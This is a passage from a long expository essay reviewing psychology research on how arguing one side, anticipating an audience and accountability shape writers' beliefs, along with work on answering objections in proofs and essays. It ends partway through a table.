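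By contrast, ordinary political disagreement about the facts shrank. Before the debate, debaters whose politics matched the proposition were 4.6 points more inclined than the others to believe facts that supported it. Afterwards the gap was 1.4 points. Many debaters had just spent the hour arguing against their own politics, so they had practised defending their assigned side but not their party's. This suggests that reading the opposing case helps writers less while they are still trying to beat it.

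The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among the less experienced debaters and 4 among the more experienced, but the gap in confidence was about 6 points for both. The adjudicators, who are mostly seasoned debaters, expected the two sides to differ. When the researchers asked them to guess by how much, those at the online tournaments predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, where the real one was 7.8. Their guesses about confidence were almost exactly right.

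The researchers also varied the prize for accuracy at the online tournaments, from €5 to €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0, which may or may not be due to chance.

Debaters might not hold these beliefs if doing so cost them more money. Suppose a debater thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true but reports 80%. Under the scoring rule, this lowers the chance of the prize by only one percentage point, or 50 cents for a €50 prize, and the researchers drew only two of each debater's answers for payment. Even the large prize therefore gave debaters little reason to be careful. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate a higher cost of self-persuasion, about €2 for the large prize, by comparing debaters with adjudicators who answered the same questions, but the adjudicators may simply have known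 more.

### Looking for arguments on one side

Janis and King's explanation fits the debaters fairly well. During the 15 minutes, debaters thought of nearly one more argument on average for their own side than for the other. Counting only arguments they considered very strong, the difference was about half an argument. If they did not allow for this imbalance when they judged the question, their beliefs would shift towards their own side, as happens to people writing for themselves.

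Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that the one-sided lists accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, 44% of the gap in confidence and 58% of the gap in donations. The donations figure means little because there was hardly any gap to explain. The estimates also assume that the lists influenced the beliefs rather than the reverse, which the experiment did not test.

Guessing may still explain the low figure for factual beliefs. Hardly any debater would have known what share of British people told a survey that they disliked the Schengen area, so most must have guessed. Someone who has just spent fifteen minutes on the drawbacks of free movement will probably guess high, however many arguments they can list for the other side. If that is what happened, counting arguments would miss most of the effect, and so would a rule requiring writers to mention a certain number of opposing points.

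The debaters' lists were already balanced, with about 3.6 arguments for their own side and 2.8 for the other. Perkins's students were far more lopsided before anyone prompted them, but the researchers asked the debaters about both sides, and debaters need to know what their opponents will say. A person can therefore prepare thoroughly for the other side's arguments and still lean towards their own.

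### Believing it in order to sound sincere

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others better. Speakers who privately doubt what they are saying may reveal it through nervous habits or inconsistencies, and believing the claim removes that risk. On this view, self-persuasion is useful to the speaker, whereas on the one-sided search account it is only a side effect of looking for arguments.

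Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in a laboratory study published in 2019, which they describe in *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020). Participants took an intelligence test and then bet money on how well they had done, so exaggerating would cost them money. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well were about 6 percentage points more confident. The researchers also raised or lowered some participants' confidence, and the more confident ones were more persuasive, through both their words and their manner.

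This is good evidence that, as the theory holds, the prospect of persuading someone can raise confidence and confidence can help people persuade. But it can't show that the first effect happens because of the second.

The debating tournaments provide some weaker evidence. The researchers had asked debaters about facts at the start, so they could tell whose assigned side happened to suit what they already believed. Adjudicators gave these debaters slightly higher marks, and did the same for debaters whose beliefs matched their side just before they spoke. None of these differences reached the usual standard for statistical significance, and Schwardmann and colleagues call them only indicative. Debaters who already believe the convenient facts may also have more to say, which would raise their marks even if sincerity had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish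 self-deception from the side-effect account.

A writer's face and voice can't give them away, so if the theory is right, writers have less reason than speakers to deceive themselves. In Solda and others (2019), one of the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues compare, people tried to persuade readers in writing that they had done well on a test. The study found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, against 0.31 in the study of spoken persuasion. This fits the theory, but the comparison is rough because the two studies recruited different people and measured confidence differently.

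Whatever causes the shift, people sometimes invest their own money based on their new belief. In another of those studies, Chen and Gesche (2017) offered some advisers a commission for recommending a particular investment. These advisers were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to buy it for themselves.

### Learning your side before reading the case

An experiment on legal disputes shows that it matters when people are assigned a side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was claiming $100,000 from the driver of a car. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had read the same testimony. Before negotiating, each privately wrote down what a fair settlement would be and guessed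 what the judge had awarded.

Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, and others only afterwards. Those who knew their roles first were about one standard deviation further apart on both questions and settled less often. By the time they answered, everyone had a role and the same reason to want a good deal, so the extra disagreement must have come from reading the testimony with a side in mind.

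Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. The standardised effects were 0.65 for the fair settlement and 0.39 for the guess about the judge, compared with 1.09 and 0.93 originally. The average effect was about half the original, but still larger than the gaps among the debaters.

A writer who settles on a thesis before reading the sources is in much the same position as someone who knows their role before opening the file. Judging by these experiments, reading first and choosing afterwards should help, but it may not help enough. In a study by the law professor Spamann, students in a mock Supreme Court argument drew the role of counsel for one side or the other. Over half of those representing the petitioner (the party that brought the appeal) predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those representing the other side.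 Students who played the judges were in between.

Some of Spamann's students learned their roles five days before the argument, before reading any of the law. Others learned them 30 minutes before. If reading with a side in mind were the main cause, the views of the students who had five days should have been further apart, but the gap was larger among those who had 30 minutes. Perhaps five days was long enough to discover that the other side had a case. The result agrees with the debating study, where 15 minutes was enough. It does not contradict the 1995 experiment, because the participants who learned their roles late in that experiment gave their opinions immediately after reading, without preparing a case.

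Telling people to be neutral seems to do little. Spamann reminded some students that they had been speaking as advocates and asked them to give their opinion now as a "neutral, sober observer". Their predictions were just as lopsided as the other students'.

Asking for something more specific works better, at least on some questions. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 students from 12 American law schools to one side of a personal injury case. Listing the weaknesses of their own side made students' predictions about the judge less biased, but did not change what they considered a fair settlement. One possible reason is that a prediction can turn out to be wrong, which gives people a reason to consider the weaknesses they listed, whereas nobody can prove a view of fairness wrong in the same way.

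Bargaining may also reduce the bias. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports simulated wage negotiations in which people playing the union and the management disagreed about what was fair. The more biased they were, the longer their strikes lasted, but their views were less biased after they negotiated than before. The debaters' views did not clearly converge, probably because negotiators lose money until they agree, while debaters only have to win. Authors are more like the negotiators when they need a reader's agreement on a shared problem, and more like the debaters when they want to defeat an opponent in print.

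### Describing someone to a person who likes them

The people in the studies so far knew which side they had been assigned, but writers can also move towards a position just by suiting their words to the reader. In 1978, Tory Higgins and William Rholes asked people to read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be seen as good or bad, and then describe him to someone who knew him and had to work out who he was. The researchers mentioned in advance that this listener either liked or disliked the man.

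People described the man more favourably to a listener who liked him, and less favourably to one who did not. When the researchers later asked them to recall the original essay as it was written, their memories were biased in the same direction as their descriptions, even if they were first asked two weeks later. Researchers call this the "saying-is-believing" effect, and Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, cite several studies that have reproduced it.

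People who knew the listener's opinion and expected to describe the man, but never did, remembered him without bias. As in Janis and King's study, people had to put the one-sided account together themselves for the effect to occur.

The effect is a problem for writers because it changes their memory of the evidence. Writers who exaggerate can normally correct the draft by going back to what they know. If their memory has shifted towards the draft, the draft will seem accurate. They would still find the error by rereading the sources or checking notes they took before they had a reader in mind.

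Echterhoff and colleagues tested whether the slanted wording alone distorts memory. In one experiment, people learned afterwards whether the listener had identified the man from their description. Everyone had written the description under the same conditions, but only those whose listener had succeeded showed the bias. In another experiment, people's memories shifted towards the view of a listener from their own group but not towards that of a listener from another group. The difference depended on how much they trusted the listener's judgement of people.

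Outsiders can have the same influence if they seem knowledgeable. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found the bias in Germans when they addressed three Turkish listeners who all agreed about the man.

Graham worried that flattering sentences come to feel true to the person who writes them. If the memory experiments apply to essays, he was in less danger than he feared, because he thought the union supporters he was flattering were mistaken. Writers are probably more at risk with readers they admire, such as colleagues or a teacher, and they are less likely to be on their guard with them. But this is a guess, because remembering a stranger's behaviour is very different from holding a view about unions.

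Essays also usually have readers who disagree with one another, but Pinelli et al. (2022) point out that very few of these studies have looked at people addressing several audiences at once. In most, people addressed one listener whose opinion they already knew, and a writer who doesn't know the reader's opinion can't lean towards it.

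## Thinking ahead to a reader whose views you do not know

Writers who don't know what the reader thinks have to prepare for whatever the reader might object to, and this can make them consider more than one side. If they know the reader's views, they can lean towards them, often without noticing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied this difference since the 1980s in his work on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone else.

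Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of an essay that Tetlock published in 1985, explains one of his main assumptions, which is that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. He also assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. This leads him to predict three responses to accountability:

- People who know what the audience thinks, and have not yet taken a position, adopt the audience's. It is the easiest one to defend.
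- People who don't know what the audience thinks, and have not yet taken a position, look for the objections a critic could raise. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism.
- People who have already taken a position look for reasons why they were right, because backing down would make them look weak. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering.

### Four policies and four audiences

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these predictions on 325 people. The participants gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, charging tuition at the University of California, a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. They rated each policy on seven-point scales, for example from unfair to fair, and had five minutes to list their thoughts and feelings. Some listed their thoughts before the ratings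 and others afterwards.

The researchers told one group that their answers were anonymous and would go to another institution. Everyone else expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's views, some heard that the person was consistently liberal, and others heard that the person was consistently conservative. All the participants learned this before rating or writing anything.

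Two coders then scored the lists of thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A writer scores higher for recognising several separate considerations, which the researchers call differentiation, and higher still for connecting them, which they call integration. The score doesn't depend on which side the writer takes. These are summaries of three answers about the death penalty:

| Score | What the participant wrote |
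|---|---|
| 1 | Execution is barbaric however evil the crime, and it is hard to see why some people don't understand this. |
| 3 | Some crimes seem to demand it, but courts make mistakes and could execute an innocent person. |
| 5 | Victims and criminals see the matter differently, and leniency is sometimes justified, so the penalty is right only when guilt is beyond doubt and the crime is especially vicious. |

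Scores of 2, 4 and 6 mark the steps in between, and nobody earned a 7. The next table gives the average scores.

| Expected audience | Listed thoughts before taking a position | Listed thoughts after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to talk with a partner whose views they didn't know, and who had not yet taken a position, wrote significantly more complex thoughts than every other group. Among people who had already taken a position by giving their ratings, those who expected any partner wrote simpler thoughts than those who expected none.

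### How people came to agree with their audience

People who knew their partner's politics shifted their views towards their partner's, as Tetlock predicted. On a scale where 7 is the most liberal, participants with no audience averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37. Those who knew nothing about their partner averaged 4.68, so they hadn't simply retreated to the middle of the scale to avoid an argument.

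However, this happened only among people who had listed their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to shift almost automatically, whether they listed their thoughts before or after. When they adjusted for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed, the shift became smaller but did not disappear. They concluded that people had tried to see the issue as their partner would and had adopted some of that view. A writer rereading a draft will find this kind of shift harder to notice than flattery, because the reasons they gave for the reader's opinion are sincere.

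People divided their thoughts more evenly between the two sides when they expected a partner who disagreed with them than when they expected one who agreed. The participants were mostly liberal and listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Among those who had not yet taken a position, people expecting a conservative had 74% of their thoughts on whichever side they had listed more thoughts for. This was about the same as for people who did not know their partner's views (75%) and less than for those expecting a liberal or no audience (82% each). However, people expecting a conservative connected their arguments less than those who did not know their partner's views.

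Taking a position made no difference to people who expected no audience. They averaged 1.64 afterwards and 1.56 before, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected a private commitment to narrow people's thinking too. This suggests that writing a conclusion at the top of a private page does less harm than announcing it. But the people without an audience were not thinking in a very complex way in either case, so the result is not a reason to write alone.

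The effect of the unknown partner was also limited. Even the highest-scoring group averaged about 2, the score for only hinting at another side, for example by qualifying a claim. Each group had only about 40 people. Because these policies have no agreed right answer, the experiment could show that people thought in a more complex way, but not that they thought better.

### When accountability helps

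In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience

- whose views they don't know,
- that cares about accuracy,
- that is interested in how they reached their judgement rather than in a particular result,
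- that is reasonably well informed, and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

Even then, accountability mainly corrects biases that come from too little attention or self-criticism, and only if people can do better without special training. It can't help someone use a statistical rule they never learned.

Few readers of essays meet all these conditions. An anonymous journal reviewer comes close, but usually sees the argument long after the writer has settled on the conclusion. Blog readers have unknown views, but the writer may not think they are well informed. In an interview with Beck (2017) for *The Atlantic*, Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He warned, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

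Fox and Staw (1979) showed how harmful the pressure to justify a past decision can be. In their experiment, business students acted as administrators whose policy was failing. The administrators were most likely to put more resources into the policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. Accountability also made it harder for them to write off what they had already spent and admit a mistake.

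Sceptical readers are often a writer's best source of corrections, so it matters why this board had the opposite effect. The administrators had already chosen the policy when they faced the board, and they could lose their jobs over it. To them, a sceptical question probably sounded like an accusation. Later research suggests that boards can avoid some of the damage by asking how people reached a decision. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports Simonson and Staw's (1992) finding that people became less attached to a failing course of action when they had to answer for how they decided than when they had to answer for the results.

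The lesson for writers is to look for critics before announcing a conclusion. An author who publishes a bold claim and then invites comments is in roughly the administrators' position, though with less to lose.

Hall (2015) lists several studies that found other kinds of harm from accountability, including one in which accountable people relied more on stereotypes about age.

### Complex thinking and correct answers

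Tetlock's case for preemptive self-criticism depends on more complex thinking leading to more accurate judgement, which is easiest to test on questions with known answers. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) had people read how real test-takers had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire, predict their answers to other items, and say how confident they were. People who knew before reading these answers that they would have to justify their predictions formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately, and were more realistic about how often they were right. Those who found out only after reading the answers did not improve in this way.

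Tetlock and Kim attributed much of the improvement to the more complex thinking. Trying harder doesn't seem to explain it alone, because in other experiments, telling people a task was important made them more overconfident.

Two years later, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) showed in *Accountability* that the same habit of mind can make people's judgments worse. An irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave a prediction unchanged, but people make weaker predictions when good evidence comes with irrelevant facts. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. The study asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 31 hours a week or 3. Some participants also learned, for example, that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80% of a separate group had judged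 each of these facts useless for predicting grades. Half of the participants expected an interview about how they used the information.

The table shows how far the predictions were, on average, from 3.0, the grade average that participants were told to predict if they had no useful information.

| What participants knew about Robert | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
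| Hours of study and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours of study and evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Hours of study and evidence pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

People who expected an interview made more use of the relevant evidence, but also of the irrelevant facts. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, and another that cheerfulness showed superficiality. When given irrelevant facts, people who expected an interview scored 2.10 for complexity, against 1.50 for those who did not. They also made slightly bolder predictions than the others when all the evidence agreed, so they were not just being cautious. The same pattern appeared when participants judged whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser.

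Participants might have assumed that the researchers would mention only facts that mattered, which would be a sensible assumption in ordinary conversation. But the researchers had told them that the information might not be useful. Each figure in the table comes from only 20 people, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

This is worrying because the interview met most of the conditions in the later review. Participants knew about it before seeing any evidence, did not know the interviewers' views, and expected questions about how they had reached their judgement. Writers who prepare for an unknown reader could easily make the same mistake. They may add a qualification for every minor point someone might raise and reach a weaker conclusion than the main evidence supports. The empty bicycle rack makes it 95% likely that the library is closed, and a remark about the weather shouldn't lower that.

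In some studies, accountability improves people's confidence judgments without improving their answers. Ruscio (2000) studied 112 people making the kind of predictions that clinicians make about patients. Accountability made their confidence more appropriate under some conditions, but it was unrelated to their accuracy. More appropriate confidence can still help a writer, since changing "certainly" to "probably" can be enough to make an argument correct.

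### Forecasters who had to answer for their results

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) describes a much larger test, in which researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Some had to answer for the quality of their reasoning, some for the accuracy of their forecasts, some for both, and a control group for neither. The paper reports that accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. This is the best evidence that accountability can improve judgement on real questions over a long period.

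Contrary to what the 1999 review would suggest, forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. One likely reason is that forecasters find out whether they were right, so over ten months they can learn which habits work. Most laboratory experiments end within an hour or so, too soon for anyone to learn much from the results. Writers who make predictions can also check whether they were right, but someone writing about why unions declined may never find out.

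Forecasters who were accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, and people who observed them became more accurate. Having to explain yourself may therefore help your readers as much as it helps you. Forecasters who were accountable for both reasoning and accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for reasoning alone, and shared their knowledge better than those accountable for accuracy alone.

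### Marking your own essay

The experiments so far examined what people think before they commit themselves. Writers also have to judge their finished drafts, and people tend to judge their own arguments leniently. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked 77 students to write a page on whether the United States should explore Mars, then grade their own essays for clarity, style, transitions, logic and persuasiveness. Some expected to defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with a graduate student who had won prizes for writing, while others believed their grades were anonymous.

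Students who expected to defend their grades gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the others gave themselves 6.82. The students had finished writing before anyone mentioned defending the grades, so accountability could affect only how they judged their essays. This fits Tetlock's account of timing quite well, because they had not yet committed themselves to an opinion of their essays.

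In a further experiment with 115 students, some heard that the graduate student was judgemental and would examine every sentence, and others heard that the graduate student was relaxed and would form no impression. Grades now ran from 1 to 11. Students who expected to defend their grades gave an average of 6.37 if the reader was judgemental and 7.78 if the reader was relaxed. Students who knew that the judgemental reader would see their essay, but did not have to defend anything, averaged 8.08. A demanding reader made students stricter only if they had to answer that reader's questions.

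Sedikides and colleagues think that people who expect to be evaluated pay attention to their own weaknesses. Students who expected a judgemental reader said they were thinking more about their faults as writers. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* (Sedikides and Herbst, 2002) reports another experiment that tested and supported this explanation.

However, the questionnaire asked about general faults in writing skill, and a student could feel inadequate as a writer without finding the weak step in an argument. Students who had to defend their grades also felt more nervous and anxious. Lower grades would be an improvement only if the students had been overrating their essays, and the researchers compared the groups' grades with one another rather than with an independent mark. They also acknowledge they can't tell whether students privately thought less of their essays or were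 just being modest in front of an expert.

The experiments suggest that imagining a harsh reader is less effective than expecting to talk to one. In one experiment, students who had to defend their grades but could stay anonymous marked their own essays about as generously as students who didn't have to. An anonymous author with a comments page may also judge their own work generously.

### Two recent tests

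One of the largest recent tests of accountability found no benefit. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, studied people's tendency to judge a wrongdoer more kindly when they themselves gain from the wrong. In the first experiment, participants did a typing task and believed someone else would decide how to divide a penalty between them and another person. They learned they had made about twice as many mistakes as the other person, so a fair decider would have given them the larger share. Some heard that the decider had given them the smaller share instead. Participants then rated the decider's moral character.

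The bias disappeared when participants were given a short explanation of it and advised to judge people by whether they had broken a norm such as fairness. But making participants accountable for their judgements did not reduce the bias in three further preregistered experiments with 2,239 people. In a fifth experiment, with 641 people, combining accountability with the explanation did not help either.

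The result matters for writers because an argument that suits its author is rather like a decision that benefits the judge. Lu and colleagues suspect that accountability failed partly because nobody was going to scrutinise the answers and nothing depended on them, which would fit the essay-grading experiments. Or the bias may work through liking, which people may not notice. If so, people asked for reasons will give sincere ones for a judgement that liking has already settled. People given a specific warning know what to look for, as did the law students who made less biased predictions after listing the weaknesses of their own side.

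*Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* (Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues, 2022) did find an effect. In the study, 73 Jewish-Israeli students read eight short descriptions of possible terrorist attacks, most of them ambiguous, and decided whether to shoot the suspect. Those who expected another researcher to interview them about their reasons chose to shoot about one fewer of the eight suspects. The effect came from students who had said a day or two earlier that they would feel little shame if civilians died by mistake, while those who expected to feel a lot of shame were cautious anyway. The researchers found a similar pattern among soldiers, whom they reminded of accountability by asking them to describe past military debriefings.

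People can become more cautious without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, illustrate this with analysts who must decide which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. Some of the evidence is ambiguous, so accountability can't prevent every error. Pressure from an audience may only change which errors an analyst makes, by changing how much evidence the analyst requires. Similarly, a writer who fears embarrassment may just say "perhaps" more often, about true and false claims alike.

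### Readers whose standards you do know

Laboratory audiences are also unusual in a way that probably makes accountability look more useful than it is. Patil and colleagues point out that in most experiments where people must answer for their reasoning, participants don't know what their evaluators count as a good way to reach a decision. They have to find an approach that almost anyone would accept, which pushes them to be even-handed. Employees usually know which procedures their managers approve of, so they can simply follow those, even if the procedures are bad.

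*Do the Right Thing* offers some evidence of this from advertising agency employees, rather than students, in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. According to the paper, accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable.

Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar danger for intelligence analysts. If politicians can punish unwelcome reports, analysts have a reason to write what the politicians want to hear. If analysts answer only to each other, they may start writing only for other analysts.

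The wording of the request can also matter. Patil and colleagues argue that a request to "justify/defend your views" sounds like a prosecution, while a request to help someone understand why you see things as you do sounds like curiosity. They think some of the benefits in laboratory studies may come from interviews that made participants feel their reasons were valued.

An unfamiliar reader is therefore useful only partly because you don't know their opinion. A student who has seen the marking scheme may not know what the examiner thinks about capital punishment, but knows that an essay with two arguments on each side and a cautious final paragraph will score well. The student can write that essay without asking which arguments are sound.

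## Putting objections on the page

An essay that mentions objections can be as weak as one that ignores them. An objection improves an argument only if the writer has to respond with a missing premise, a better reason, a more modest conclusion or some other change. Mathematicians are the strictest about answering objections, although the objections rarely appear in their finished proofs.

### Prover and Skeptic

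Dutilh Novaes, in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, describes a proof as a dialogue between two fictitious people with opposite goals. Prover wants to establish a conclusion, and Skeptic wants to prevent this, though not at all costs. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises, then puts forward statements that are supposed to follow from them. Skeptic has three moves:

- granting a premise for the sake of the argument,
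- giving a counterexample, which is a case where everything granted so far is true but Prover's next statement is false, and
- asking for clarification when a step isn't clear enough to be convincing.

On this account, a good proof convinces a fair but tough opponent. Suppose Prover claims that among any three positive whole numbers, two add up to a number that isn't prime. The first draft of the proof has three steps.

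1. Two of the three numbers are both odd or both even.
2. Those two add up to an even number.
3. Even numbers aren't prime, so their sum isn't prime.

Skeptic grants that the numbers are positive and whole, but asks why step 1 must be true. Prover replies that every whole number is either odd or even, a premise the draft left out, so at least two of the three must be of the same kind. Skeptic asks about step 2, and Prover writes two odd numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, which add up to 2(*a* + *b* + 1). The same method works for two even numbers.

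At step 3, Skeptic points out that 2 is both even and prime. This could be a slip in the wording, so Skeptic checks whether it leads to a counterexample and finds 1, 1 and 1. Every pair adds up to 2, so the claim itself is false.

Prover can fix the claim by requiring the three numbers to be different. Two different odd numbers add up to at least 1 + 3 = 4, two different even numbers add up to at least 2 + 4 = 6, and no even number above 2 is prime. Someone who had only tried examples like 4, 7 and 12 would not have noticed that the claim needed the word "different".

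Skeptic needs counterexamples to test whether a step in a proof is correct and requests for clarification to test whether a reader can see that it is. Dutilh Novaes illustrates this with a Prover who gets Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of number theory and then immediately states Fermat's Last Theorem. Skeptic can't give a counterexample, because the theorem is true, as Andrew Wiles proved, but this "proof" would not persuade anyone or explain why the theorem is true.

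Only Prover's voice appears in a written proof. Dutilh Novaes explains that mathematicians have "silenced" Skeptic by building the role into their rules for writing proofs, which require every step to be immune to counterexamples and the proof to be detailed enough for its intended audience. A reader of her post objected that proofs are not literally dialogues, and that calling the dialogue a helpful way to think about them says little. She accepts the first point, but thinks that proofs keep enough of their origins in Greek debate for the comparison to be more than a teaching aid. Writers can use the idea even if she is wrong about that.

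Winning the game doesn't guarantee that an argument is correct, because Skeptic grants the premises even if they are false. The game also has to be adapted for arguments that claim less than certainty. For example, the library is sometimes open when its bicycle rack is empty, perhaps because all the staff walked, but this doesn't refute "the library is very probably closed". A fair sceptic would ask how often the rack is empty when the library is open. The answer, 5% of open days, helps to settle whether "very probably" is justified.

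### A duty with no clear end

The philosopher Ralph Johnson argues in *Manifest Rationality* (2000) that an argument is incomplete until its author has answered the standard objections to it. He calls the reasons and conclusion the argument's "illative core", and the replies to objections and rival positions its "dialectical tier". He thinks that arguers are trying to persuade people rationally, and that a reader who knows of a serious objection the author has ignored has good reason not to be persuaded.

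Trudy Govier, another philosopher of argument, replied that this duty seems to have no end. An answer to an objection is itself an argument, so by Johnson's rule the author must also answer objections to it, and then objections to those answers. If the original argument and every answer each raised two objections, four rounds would require 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 answers.

Limiting the duty to standard objections makes it more manageable, but this helps less when the idea is new. Someone writing about capital punishment can find the standard objections in a textbook, whereas a new idea may not have drawn any objections yet.

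An argument can also be correct without answering any objections, as when the man told his neighbour about the notice on the library door. Johnson's duty seems more useful as advice on writing for readers who can't tell how the writer chose the evidence. Answering the main objections shows them that the writer has looked at the other side. Writers can reasonably stop when the remaining objections are very unlikely to be right, or would hardly change the conclusion if they were. If the man argues from the empty rack, he should probably mention that the staff may have walked, but he can leave out the possibility that a thief took every bicycle.

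### What student writers leave out

Many students do not mention a single objection. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, asked 86 psychology students to write about a proposal to make everyone at their university study mathematics for two years. All but two disliked it. The students could read and take notes on eight short web pages for the proposal and eight against it before writing an essay on an assigned side. Wolfe and Britt called an essay biased only if it left out the other side completely, since they thought it reasonable for an author to give more arguments for one side.

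Half of the students could read as many or as few pages as they liked. The researchers gave the others the same freedom but told them to read enough for "a balanced understanding" of both sides. This table shows the share of essays that never mentioned the other side:

| Side of the essay | Free to read as they liked | Told to get a balanced understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Against the requirement (the popular side) | 56% | 11% |
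| For the requirement (the unpopular side) | 43% | 43% |
| Both | 50% | 28% |

The instruction helped only students who agreed with the side they were defending, but each group had only about 20 students. Perhaps the other students already had objections to the requirement in mind and thought their job was to suppress them.

Even the students who knew their side before they started reading opened, on average, more than six of the eight pages against it. But among those the researchers had not asked for balance, 42% wrote down nothing from those pages, compared with 4% of all the other students. Of the students who took no notes from the other side, 79% also left it out of their essays, compared with 35% of the rest. A writer can therefore read widely and still lose the objections when taking notes.

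Some students seemed to think that a good argument does not mention the other side. When the researchers asked what makes a good argument, students who had ignored the other side were more than twice as likely to mention facts as those who had not. One wrote that anyone can be won over with enough facts. In a second experiment, 84 students read a text designed to correct the idea that a good argument leaves out the other side. The text reduced the bias toward ignoring the other side among students who were good at arguing but increased it among those who were not.

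Professional writers usually mention the other side. In an earlier study of 35 published opinion pieces, Wolfe and Britt found that 93% of the longer essays did so, as did all of the *USA Today* editorials and 70% of the newspaper's shorter opposing pieces. Between half and two-thirds of their students had left it out. Writing for real readers may be part of the reason, but professionals also have more practice, and editors reject many one-sided drafts.

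### Goals that bring in the other side

Telling people to persuade can make them write fewer objections. Michael Nussbaum and CarolAnne Kardash (2005) had undergraduates write about whether television violence makes children more aggressive. Students told to give counterarguments and rebut them included more of both. In a second experiment, students whose goal was to persuade tended to include fewer counterarguments than students who were only expressing an opinion. Hart, Wolfe and colleagues (2024) report in *Beliefs influence argumentative essay writing* that Nussbaum and Kardash also found that students with more extreme opinions were less likely to include counterarguments, though other studies have not.

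Writers seem more likely to address objections when they think about the reader than when they try to win. Midgette, Haria and MacArthur (2008), in *The effects of content and audience awareness goals for revision*, randomly gave fifth- and eighth-grade pupils one of three goals for revising a persuasive essay: a general goal, improving the content, or improving both the content and how well it communicated with an audience. Pupils with the audience goal were the most likely to consider opposing positions and rebut them. The word "persuade" may prompt writers to look for reasons on their own side, whereas picturing a reader reminds them what that reader might say.

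More specific goals also help adults. Fan (2019), in *The Effects of Critical Questions on Undergraduate Students' Argumentative Writing*, compared a general goal for revising an essay with three more detailed ones. The first listed what an argumentative essay should contain, the second gave critical questions about two common types of argument, and the third combined them. Students given any of the detailed goals wrote better essays than students given the general one. But only those given the list, with or without the questions, wrote more rebuttals, more alternative positions and more reasons for those positions.

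Teaching can have a similar effect. Christopher Wolfe, Anne Britt and Jodie Butler (2009) found that a short tutorial on the parts of an argument, including the other side's case, made students less likely to leave that case out.

These experiments mostly measure whether an essay includes an objection, and less often whether the objection is good. Students told to include one can choose an objection that is easy to answer, and the quality scores don't always rule this out. Wolfe and Britt's students wrote slightly better essays when asked for a balanced understanding, but the markers gave extra credit for mentioning the other side, so some of that improvement came from the scoring method.

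### Writing both voices

Zavala and Kuhn (2017), in *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, went further and had some students write the sceptic's part in full. They gave 60 undergraduates a list of a city's problems, such as high rents and teenage crime, and lists of what two mayoral candidates promised to do. Half of the students wrote a dialogue between two television commentators who supported different candidates, and the other half wrote an essay on the candidates' merits. Everyone then wrote a short television script in favour of the candidate they preferred.

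The scripts had to argue for one side, so the researchers could see whether writing a dialogue had improved a one-sided case. The two groups' scripts were about the same length, but their content differed a good deal.

| Result | Wrote a dialogue first | Wrote an essay first |
|---|---|---|
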